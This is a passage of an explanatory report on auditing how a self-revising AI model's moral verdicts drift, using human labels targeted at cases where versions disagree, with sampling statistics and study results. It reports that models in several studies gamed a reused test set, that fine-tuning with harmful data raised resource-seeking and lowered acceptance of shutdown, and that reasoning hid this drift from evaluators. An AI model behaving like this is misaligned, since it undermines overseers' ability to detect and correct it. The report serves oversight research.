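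Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, applied the idea in medicine. Their company, Medtronic, makes implanted heart monitors that send recordings to a neural network, which checks them for an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. An old and a new network disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, so experts had to label only those 7%. Musgrove and colleagues estimated from those labels that the new network correctly dismissed 87.5% of the recordings that did not show the condition. On a separate set of 1,372 recordings, all labelled by experts, the figure was 88.9%.

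The match is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on which score is used for the old network. Labels on flips can show only the change between the networks, which here was an improvement of 14.8 percentage points. To estimate the new network's score, Musgrove and colleagues added this to the old network's score from an earlier study, 72.7%. But the old network scored 81.4% in the fully labelled set, and adding the same improvement to that score would put the new network above 96%. The two sets came from different patients, which may explain some of the gap.

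They warn that the old score can go out of date if the patients change or if experts start to label differently. Moral opinion changes too, so a developer who correctly measures a one-point fall and subtracts it from last year's level of agreement may still be wrong about how often the model agrees with people today.

### An audit that can end without any labels

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a complete procedure on the identity Δ = E[D·A]. The developer first chooses a tolerance ε, the largest fall in agreement they would accept, for example one percentage point.

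First, both versions judge a stream of unlabelled cases while the developer tracks an upper confidence limit on the flip rate. If this limit drops below the tolerance ε, the audit ends, because agreement with people could not have fallen by more than ε even if they sided with the old version on every flip.

If there are too many flips for that, the labelling stage sends a random share of them to people. Each answer enters the estimate as D/π(x), where π(x) is the flip's chance of being selected, so a flip with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The developer updates a confidence interval for Δ as the answers arrive. The new version passes once the whole interval is below ε, and an alarm goes off once the whole interval is above zero. The developer can check the result after every label and stop at any point, because the intervals are wide enough to allow for repeated checks.

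An AI judge can help set the inclusion probabilities by guessing which flips are for the worse. A bad judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the result, as long as every flip keeps some minimum chance of selection. The developer must also decide whether to request a case's label before learning anything about that label. A team that adds cases because users complained about the new verdicts breaks this rule, since each complaint is already a human judgment of the case.

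The number of labels depends on both ρ and ε. With n labels, the standard error is roughly ρ/√n if they go to flips and √(ρ/n) if they go to random cases. To bring it down to ε, the developer needs on the order of

- ρ²/ε² labels on flips, or
- ρ/ε² labels on random cases.

Balachandran proves that no method can beat the lower of these rates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The proof compares two hypothetical populations of human judges. One sides with the old version on exactly half of the flips, and the other does so slightly more often, just enough for agreement to fall by ε. The models' verdicts are the same in both cases, so only labels on flips can distinguish the populations. With a 5% flip rate and a tolerance of one point, this is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the inequality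 in the proof gives a minimum of about 130 labels on average. If the developer labels random cases without first checking which ones flipped, the minimum is about 2,600.

The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new models, with correct labels available for checking the results. Of these pairs, 715 were classifiers of text, documents or images. The other 70 were Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news story. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended without using any labels.

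In a further 163 audits of harmless updates, the flip rate was too high for the label-free stage to clear the update. These audits took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical method labelled every case it processed. In the main set of tests, the procedure caught 651 of 660 drops in accuracy of at least two points, and it raised no alarm in 2,406 audits where accuracy had not fallen.

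A smaller comparison suggests that the saving comes from restricting labels to flips. On 29 harmless updates with flip rates between 1% and 20%, labelling every case took a median of 2,098 labels. Letting a judge model pick suspicious cases from the whole stream reduced this only to about 1,950, while labelling only flips reduced it to 70. Balachandran had to adapt the rival methods for this test, so better versions may exist. Still, a developer who ranks the whole pool by low confidence probably won't save many labels when measuring change.

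### Where the guarantee stops

All of these tasks were classification problems with definite answers, and none involved moral judgment. The language models were also tiny by current standards, although the proof holds for models of any size, provided that scoring is based only on the verdict.

An extension covers scores that vary smoothly with the model's probabilities, and it suits noisy moral verdicts well. Suppose people call the secret recording wrong. A version that answers "wrong" with probability p agrees with them a fraction p of the time, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.30 costs the model half a case. The missed wedding, where p moved by only 0.04, can't cost or gain it more than 0.04 of a case, however often single runs flip. For the pool as a whole,

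|Δ| ≤ average of |p_new(x) − p_old(x)|.

The right-hand side is the average change score. A developer who samples cases in proportion to that score, and corrects for their unequal chances of being picked, would use few labels on cases like the wedding.

Neither form of the guarantee covers free-text answers rated by a judge, or preference scores like those used to train chatbots. For example, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how their Gemma model replied to people asking for everyday advice. After training, the share of replies that accepted the asker's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Two pieces of advice almost never match word for word, so nearly every case would count as a flip and targeted queries would no longer save labels.

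The mix of cases also has to stay stable during the audit. In simulations where it shifted gradually, the 95% intervals missed the moving average at some point in 6.4% of runs. Sudden bursts of unusual cases raised this to 15.9%. Restarting the interval every 2,000 cases brought the miss rate per window to 0.01% for gradual shifts and 6.5% for bursts. A fixed case pool avoids this problem, though people's opinions could still shift if the labelling takes months.

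### Many revisions in a row

A self-revising model may go through dozens of versions, and each change can look like an improvement by chance. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models adopt any change to their prompts that raised their score on a small, reused set of maths or science questions. Even when no real improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those did not raise scores on fresh questions.

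The proposed replacement is a betting game that uses only cases where one version is right and the other wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new version in each case. The stake grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the old one is. The new version replaces the old one only if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of that is at most 5%. With this rule, the models adopted almost no useless changes.

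Betting half the stake on each flip is risky, however, because the stake grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the flips. The rule would therefore usually reject a revision that people preferred on 60% of them. If it bet a fifth of the stake instead, it would accept such a revision after about 150 flips. In ZayxShawn's experiments, an answer key settled each flip, but with moral verdicts each flip would need a human label.

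The 5% limit also applies to each revision separately, so a run with 200 useless revisions could accept ten of them. Balachandran instead divides a single error budget among all the audits, giving the k-th audit a share proportional to 1/k². With a total of 5%, the first audit gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, and the sum stays within 5% however many follow. The number of labels an audit needs grows only logarithmically as its share shrinks, so the tenth audit needs roughly twice as many as the first.

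This schedule prevents false verdicts, but losses that the developer has agreed to tolerate can still add up. Twenty revisions could each lose 0.9 points, correctly pass a one-point test, and together leave the model 18 points further from people. The developer can catch this by also auditing the latest version against one from before the first revision, since the identity holds for any two versions. The same audit can catch slow movement on a single case. Versions that far apart will usually have more flips between them, so the audit will need more labels.

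### Measures that flips can't settle

Agreement counts every case equally, which isn't always what a developer wants. If only a few requests in a thousand are harmful, a model that approves everything will agree with people almost all the time. A common alternative is the F1 score, which for "wrong" verdicts is

F1 = 2 × (cases that both the model and people call wrong) / (cases the model calls wrong + cases people call wrong).

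*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-item example to show that labels on flips may not reveal which model has the higher F1. Put in moral terms, the old version calls three cases wrong, and the new version calls those three and another three wrong. People label the three flips and call only one of them wrong. The example also assumes the developer knows that people would call four of the ten cases wrong, so the other three must be among the seven cases that did not flip.

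| Where the other three "wrong" labels fall | Agreement, old → new | F1, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| On cases that both versions call acceptable | 30% → 20% | 0 → 0.20 |
| On the cases that both versions call wrong | 90% → 80% | 0.86 → 0.80 |

The labels on the flips are identical in both rows, so agreement falls by ten points in each, but F1 rises in one row and falls in the other. The new version calls more cases morally wrong, which makes the denominator of its F1 larger, so each case that both versions correctly call wrong adds less to the new version's score. If both versions call the same number of cases wrong, the labels on the flips determine which F1 is higher. A model that has become stricter or more permissive doesn't meet that condition.

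This also happens with larger samples. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues made 3,200 comparisons between classifiers on batches of 500 items, with tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malicious software. In about a fifth of the comparisons, either model could still have been ahead by 0.01 or more in F1 after all the flips were labelled. But after an average of 55 labels on flips, about 20 more on other cases were enough to choose a model whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the better one's.

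Measures that involve confidence need far more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studied classifiers that answer their most confident cases first and may leave the rest unanswered. Two versions can give identical verdicts and still differ on such a measure, because one is more confident about its mistakes. In 108 comparisons, labels on flips were always enough to determine which classifier was more accurate, but never which was better by the confidence-based measure. That took at least 56% of all the labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which ones to read. A developer who wants to know whether a revised model still hands the right moral questions to a human reviewer would face the same difficulty.

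### The missing test on moral verdicts

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for moral verdicts as well as heart recordings. The saving in labels depends on the flip rate, but none of these studies measured how often a self-revising model's moral verdicts flip from one version to the next. Turning reasoning on or off gives flip rates of 1% to 9%. Flips would be roughly 100 times as efficient as random cases at the low end of that range and 11 times at the high end. But moral verdicts can be much less stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma in the third person flipped 27% of verdicts, and a revision that flipped as many would leave less than a fourfold saving.

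Noise alone would probably make labels necessary in most moral audits. With a tolerance of one point, an audit can end without labels only if the flip rate is below 1%, and even the steadiest Claude models exceed that between runs of the same model. To avoid labeling, the developer would have to loosen the tolerance, take a majority over several runs, or work with probabilities.

A first test could use existing data, such as the 709 fables on which the Gemma model became slightly less accurate after its training. A researcher could hide the fables' reference answers, reveal them only where the old and new versions differ, and count how many answers are needed to detect the drop in accuracy. Repeating this with randomly chosen fables would show how many labels targeting saves. The saving would probably be smaller than 1/ρ suggests, because each fable has five possible answers and some flips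 would go from one wrong answer to another. Reference answers also aren't fresh human judgments, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison on cases like the secret recording, with people labelling both the flips and the random sample.

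## Which moral changes do targeted queries fail to see?

Labels on flips don't show whether the verdicts that stayed the same are wrong. A developer can use the other selection scores to find some errors among the unchanged verdicts, but can still miss many.

### Confident errors that stay the same

In the pool of 100,000 cases, the revision flipped 5% of the verdicts and left the other 95,000 unchanged. If people now reject 4% of the unchanged verdicts, that is 3,800 cases, or 3.8 points of disagreement with people. Queries that depend on a flip cannot find these cases, even if the developer pays for labels on all 5,000 flips. A random sample of 200 cases from the whole pool would contain about eight of them (200 × 0.038 = 7.6). Both versions of the model make these errors, so they are not moral drift, but they reduce its agreement with people almost four times as much as the one-point drift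 in that example.

The developer can find some of these moral changes by looking for low confidence, if the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Its "unknown unknowns" are errors that a model makes with high confidence, often because its training data did not represent the cases it later meets. Its example is an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning that looks for low confidence can't discover these errors.

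Recent language models seem confident about many moral questions that divide people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 132 people and 22 models 20 dilemmas, each a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. On 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models' probabilities of breaking the rule fell in that range on at most 20% of the dilemmas. The older Claude 3 Haiku's fell in that range on half of them. A developer who sends low-confidence cases to people would therefore send many of Haiku's and very few of GPT-5.1's, although both models matched people equally often, on 45% of the dilemmas.

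Some of these mismatches arose because a model took a firm side where people were split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also found that models came close to people's answers on dilemmas where people agreed, but that on the most divided ones the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

### Fewer warning signs without better judgment

Self-revision may make these errors harder to find. The clearest example is the Gemma model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on its own judgments of moral arguments. Its 156 training dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic solver had confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. If its preference between two answers depended on their order, the pair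 counted as a tie.

They tested the model on three sets of questions that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (680 ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect (1,391 everyday posts) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story, even when the other party tells it | 45.3% | 44.0% |
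| Model picks the right moral for a fable (709 fables) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". It had learned to sound decisive, but it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before and did slightly worse on the fables. An inability to judge arguments doesn't explain these results, because on pairs of human-written arguments that the model could decide both before and after training, it picked the one people preferred 82% of the time both times.

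Stable verdicts were also easy to produce without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, swapping the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts. Even arbitrary examples reduced the figure to 4.3%.

The number of ambiguous scenarios on which the verdict depended on the order of the options fell from about 97 to about 45. This suggests that training can weaken an instability signal without improving the judgments behind it. The study did not test this directly, because it measured stability and accuracy on different questions. The ambiguous scenarios had no correct answers, so nobody knows whether people would have objected to the verdicts that became stable. Two variants of the training produced the same pattern, but each variant had only one run, and every run used the same small model.

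Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found something similar on factual questions, where correct answers exist. In each of five rounds, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident. On the 120 questions it was most confident about, errors rose from about 16 to 24, which lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 80.0%.

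The general rise in confidence would matter to a developer who sends people every case below a fixed level of confidence, since fewer cases would qualify each round. It would not matter much to a developer who always sends the 300 least confident cases, because the ranking could stay the same. The eight extra errors are a problem for both developers because they are among the cases the model is most confident about, which neither developer would send to people.

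Training a model on its own output doesn't have to raise its confidence. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the rise to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that leaves out unlikely words when the model writes. In a single run without either, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat. Rewards can also raise confidence, however. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that, when training rewards a model for being certain, sampling more answers per question could strengthen its confidence in wrong ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes models that trained on the answers they gave most often, improved at first and then collapsed.

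### Slow change

Suppose a developer investigates any revision that flips more than 2% of verdicts. Ten revisions in a row each flip 1%, always from "wrong" to "acceptable", so none is investigated. A verdict can change in that direction only once, so each revision flips different cases, and after the tenth the model differs from its first version on 10% of the pool. If people side with the first version on 60% of those cases, the model's agreement with people has fallen by two percentage points.

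Adding up the flips from each round is not a reliable substitute for comparing the first version with the last. Suppose 1% of verdicts flip in each of ten revisions. The flips add up to 10% whether or not the same cases flip each time, but the direct comparison gives a flip rate of 10% if different cases flip in each round and zero if the same cases flip back and forth.

In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty in the model's own answers fell by about a fifth in each round, or 60% over four rounds. To correct for the growing confidence, they rescaled each new version until its average uncertainty on the test questions matched that of the starting model, which they had calibrated beforehand. This needed no new labels and worked nearly as well as recalibrating with labels every round. Rescaling can't in general repair the ranking, though, so the extra mistakes among the most confident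 answers would remain.

The early version must also stay the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is another reason to compare against saved answers when using a commercial model.

### Errors that a whole committee shares

A committee can expose a confident error if at least one member gets the case right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions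 had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. This task is closer to moral judgment because the ratings can only be compared with what people think. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

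When "wrong" and "acceptable" are the only possible verdicts, two mistaken models always agree. What matters then is how often they are mistaken about the same case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If both models are wrong on 20% of cases and r is 0.36, they are wrong together on 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate but less similar model, so that r falls to 0.26, reduces this only to 8.2%. Replacing it with one that is wrong half as often, with r still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%.

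Gorbett and colleagues got similar results when they had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation (r) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer who adds a rival company's model to the committee therefore can't assume that it will catch errors that the others miss.

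*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected new human labels for 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases, but matched each other on 91% on average. Because each case had two possible answers, these averages imply that a typical pair of models departed from the majority together on about 7% of cases. If the models had departed from it independently, the figure would have been about 1.3%. As a rough estimate, when one of these models departs from the majority, a second disagrees with it only about four times in ten.

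Larger committees help less than their size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes in a committee of k members whose errors have an average correlation of r:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they gave the same wrong answer as each other on each of those 51, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

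A disagreement score can reveal a mistake that a majority vote would miss, because only one model has to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and their majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so nearly every mistake would have caused some disagreement. However, a lone dissenter doesn't produce a high score. If one model of 15 calls a case wrong and the rest call it acceptable, the standard deviation of their verdicts is 0.25, half that of an even split. A developer with only 300 labels may use them all on cases with higher scores.

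Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. The developer asks each model about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. In a moral case, the statements might be that the secret recording is wrong and that it is acceptable. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The check works only when the models contradict themselves, so it finds nothing if both consistently call the recording acceptable, even if people judge it wrong.

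Models appear to share some moral leanings. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. In one scenario, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the paired version, the friend will do it unless someone objects. A model that answers "no" both times, first to telling the friend to go ahead and then to stopping the friend, has chosen opposite outcomes for the deer, and its only consistent preference is for inaction. All eight models did this on some of the 218 scenarios, from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios likely to provoke the bias, so these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas.

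People have this bias too, but *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* found it to be stronger in language models than in a representative sample of 285 Americans. Kirgis also found that, compared with the average American, most models gave too much weight to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise and too little to those that conservatives emphasise. If a whole committee shares such a leaning on a case, that case will probably never reach a person.

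### The same verdict for a different reason

In one case used by Machidon and colleagues, a driver who should pay at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. The human annotators and the models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across cases about duties and excuses, where the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

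The annotators also disagreed with each other about which moral principles lay behind these verdicts. The overlap between two people's selections was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.24 between a person and a model. So a model isn't always at fault when its reasons differ from a person's.

A change in a model's reason for a verdict can matter later even if the verdict stays the same, because the reason affects what happens in the next case. Suppose the old version of a model judges a secret recording wrong because the colleague hasn't agreed to it, and the new version judges it wrong because company policy forbids it. The verdict hasn't flipped, and both versions may be equally confident. If the company then drops the policy, the new version will call the recording acceptable and the old one will still call it wrong. The developer will see this flip only if the pool contains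 the same case without the policy.

Sauter and Schirmer tested variants of this kind by changing one feature of a dilemma at a time, such as by making the person in need a relative instead of a stranger. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it would respond to the changes as people did. People's answers shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, which made them 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule. For most models, the largest shift came when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking it. A pool of only the original dilemmas would not reveal these differences.

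Asking the models for their reasons is a less dependable test. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that they justified their choices in much the same elevated moral language whatever the dilemma. Some models gave justifications that did not fit the action they had chosen.

### People who change their minds

Human opinion can change even when the model doesn't. If nobody revises a model, its flip rate is zero apart from noise, so an audit of flips would identify no cases to send back to human judges, even if people had come to disagree with 5% of its verdicts.

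This can also confuse a comparison between two versions. Let A(v, t) be the share of cases on which version v agrees with people at time t. Then

A(new, today) − A(old, last year) = [A(new, today) − A(old, today)] + [A(old, today) − A(old, last year)].

Labels on flips measure the first bracket, the effect of the revision, but not the second, the effect of people changing their minds. Suppose the old version agreed with people on 90% of cases last year and the new one agrees with them on 87% today. If today's labels on flips show that the revision lost one point, changes in opinion account for the other two. The developer can't measure the effect of those changes from flips alone, because the two versions may agree on most of the cases where opinion moved.

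Novelty scores can make the problem worse. Once a person has labelled the case of the chatbot trained on a dead employee's emails, its novelty drops to zero. People may come to feel differently about such chatbots after living with them for a few years, but none of the four scores would send the case back to them, because it is no longer new, the model hasn't changed its verdict, and the whole committee is confident about it. One simple fix is to measure novelty only against recent labels, so that old cases eventually count as new.

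### Cases and settings outside the pool

Flip rates and error rates describe only the cases in the pool. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral priorities in much the same order in English and Chinese but judged more leniently in Chinese. Suppose a revision flips 1% of verdicts in English and 10% in Chinese, and a fifth of users write in Chinese. The flip rate in use would be 2.8%, but a developer with an English-only pool would measure 1%. Sampling that pool at random would not reveal the difference, because it contains no Chinese cases.

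A pool can also contain so few cases of the right kind that a large change barely shows. Kaplan trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The tests afterwards mostly covered other topics, such as whether a model would seek more resources than its task required, accept being shut down, or refuse a dangerous request. An AI classifier marked each answer as aligned or not.

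In a preliminary run with Qwen, fully harmful training lowered the share of aligned answers by 2.6 points across seven kinds of test, which was within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on the self-interest questions, which are about seeking resources. Kaplan then wrote 30 new self-interest questions, each in six wordings, and the share still fell by 12 points. If such questions made up 2% of a case pool, that 12-point fall would lower the overall score by 0.24 points.

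The results also depended heavily on whether Qwen reasoned before it answered. This table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. Llama has no reasoning phase, and Kaplan did not test it at the two lower doses.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
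| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a dose of 75%, Qwen seemed unharmed when it reasoned first, on a test that could reliably detect a shift of about three points. With reasoning switched off, the same model's score fell by 30 points. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Readings of its internal activity had also moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version.

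A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the score on self-interest fell 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a few sentences. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning harm and covering it up, because its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Reasoning may have hidden the change because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason.

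If moral verdicts behave the same way, a developer who compares versions only with reasoning on could find very few flips and so send few cases to human judges. Users who turn reasoning off to save time or money would then be using the model in a setting that nobody had checked. The developer can avoid this by running the pool in every setting users can choose. This takes more computing time but requires no extra labels until flips appear.

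Kaplan deliberately induced this drift with harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-revision has the same effect. The models were also small, as was the Gemma model that trained on its own moral arguments. Kaplan mentions an earlier study of a 32-billion-parameter model in which the effects of training on entirely harmful data were visible in the reasoning, as they were in Qwen. That study didn't test doses of harmful data between zero and 100%, where Qwen's drift was hardest to see in its reasoning.

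## How can targeted and random cases be combined?

A random sample of the pool would catch many of the errors that targeted queries miss, so a developer may want to buy labels on both flips and unchanged verdicts. Combining the results takes some care, because flips are then much more likely than other cases to be sent to a human judge.

### A thousand labels in two groups

Suppose the developer now has 1,000 labels for the same pool of 100,000 cases, 5,000 of them flips, and wants to know the overall disagreement rate, meaning the share of the new version's verdicts that people reject. The developer uses 600 labels on random flips and 400 on random cases from the other 95,000. People reject the new verdict on 360 of the flips (60%) and 16 of the other cases (4%).

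That is 376 rejections in 1,000 labels, a raw rate of 37.6%. This rate is far too high as an estimate for the pool, because flips make up 60% of the sample and only 5% of the pool. Other selection scores have the same effect. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Active Testing* that labelling the cases a model is least sure about will probably overstate its error, since those cases tend to be harder than average.

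The developer can repair this because the inclusion probabilities are known. Each flip had a chance of 600/5,000, or 0.12, of reaching a person, so each labelled flip stands for 1/0.12 = 8.3 flips in the pool. Each of the other cases had a chance of 400/95,000, so each labelled one stands for 237.5. The estimated number of rejected verdicts is

360 × 8.33 + 16 × 237.5 = 3,000 + 3,800 = 6,800,

which is 6.8% of the pool. This is inverse-probability weighting, and survey statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires a random draw within each group, because otherwise there is no known probability to divide by.

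### Adding a prediction for every case

The weighted count uses only the labelled cases. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a prediction for each of the others. Their estimate is the average, over all N cases in the pool, of

f(x) + (y − f(x)) · ξ/π(x).

The symbols have these meanings in a moral audit:

- x is a case, and y is 1 if people would reject the new verdict on it and 0 if they would accept it.
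- f(x) is a prediction of y, for example from an AI judge that hasn't seen the human label.
- π(x) is the inclusion probability.
- ξ is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if it doesn't.

Every case contributes its prediction, and the labelled cases also contribute a correction that makes the estimate unbiased. Over many repeated draws for the same case, ξ/π(x) averages π(x) × 1/π(x) = 1, because ξ is 1 with probability π(x) and 0 otherwise. The whole expression therefore averages f(x) + (y − f(x)) = y, however bad the prediction f(x) is.

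Suppose the AI judge predicts that people will accept the new verdict on the secret recording (f = 0), but they would reject it (y = 1). If the inclusion probability is 0.1, the case contributes 10 when it is included and 0 when it is not. Its average contribution is therefore 1, which equals y.

If f is 0 everywhere, the formula reduces to the weighted count. The same happens if the developer uses the new version's own verdicts to predict people's, because this amounts to predicting that people never reject anything. A useful f has to come from a source other than those verdicts.

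Good predictions make the estimate more precise. For cases drawn independently, its variance is

(1/N) · ( Var(y) + E[(y − f(x))² · (1/π(x) − 1)] ).

A wrong prediction adds most to the variance where π(x) is small, so the best rule makes π(x) proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, √E[(y − f(x))² | x]. Nobody knows this size in advance, so for yes-or-no labels Zrnic and Candès use the low-confidence score instead, where p is now the predicted probability that people will reject the verdict.

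They tried the method on a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US presidential election. A model used respondents' backgrounds, including their politics, to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the vote. The method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample to reach the same precision, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample that used the same predictions. If a plain sample needs 1,000 answers, using predictions reduces that to roughly 200, and also choosing whom to ask reduces it to 150.

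An American's opinion of Biden is fairly easy to predict from party affiliation. Predicting which moral verdicts people will reject is probably much harder, especially for an AI judge that shares the audited model's errors. In the survey, a model trained on only ten answers predicted poorly, and targeting could then do worse than random selection. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and targeting then saved about 30% compared with random selection.

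A developer may have to compute the selection scores with the same model that is under audit. As in Balachandran's audit, poor scores can waste labels but can't bias the estimate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of AI labellers and online comments, proves that this holds even if the AI labeller has access to the human labels and gives deliberately misleading scores, provided that every case has a positive inclusion probability, fixed before anyone labels it. The scores can also be out of date. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), several AI systems read administrative texts, and their pattern of votes helped to determine which texts went to a person. The AI systems followed an older version of the coding instructions than the human reader, but the estimate was still valid because the inclusion probabilities were known.

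### Change and level need different splits

The 600/400 split gives an unbiased estimate of the level, but not a very precise one. Its squared standard error has one term for each group:

0.05² × 0.24/600 + 0.95² × 0.0384/400.

The numbers 0.24 and 0.0384 are the variances of a yes-or-no answer when the chance of "yes" is 60% and 4%, respectively. The square root of the sum is 0.94 percentage points. A thousand labels drawn at random from the whole pool would give √(0.068 × 0.932/1,000), or 0.80 points, so targeting has made the estimate less precise. About 99% of the variance comes from the 400 labels on unchanged verdicts.

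The same labels measure the change between versions precisely. Only flips can affect that change, so the 600 labels on them give a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the random sample.

For the level, the best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, describe this rule, known as Neyman allocation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.49 for flips and 0.196 for the rest:

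- flips: 5,000 × 0.49 = 2,450
- other cases: 95,000 × 0.196 = 18,620

Flips should therefore get about 12% of the labels. Each flip is still 2.5 times as likely as any other case to be sent to a human judge, because its answer is harder to guess, but other cases outnumber flips 19 to 1.

| How the 1,000 labels are spent | Standard error of the level | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 0.80 points | 0.71 points |
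| 116 on flips, 884 on other cases | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 300 on flips, 700 on other cases | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 600 on flips, 400 on other cases | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| All on flips | no estimate | 0.15 |

The right split depends on whether the developer wants to measure change or level. A developer deciding whether to release a revision cares mostly about change and should use a large share of the labels on flips, while one reporting how often the model agrees with people should use most of them on other cases. For a developer who needs both, 300 labels on flips looks like a sensible compromise, because it gives better estimates of both than the random sample does. In this example, the level estimate becomes worse than the random sample's only when more than about 440 labels go to flips.

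The developer can also divide the unchanged verdicts further. Suppose people reject 40% of the 5,000 least confident verdicts and 2% of the other 90,000, which still makes 3,800 rejections. With three groups and the best split among them, the standard error of the level falls from 0.67 to 0.55 points. This works only if people reject low-confidence verdicts more often, which may not be true after a revision that has made the model more decisive.

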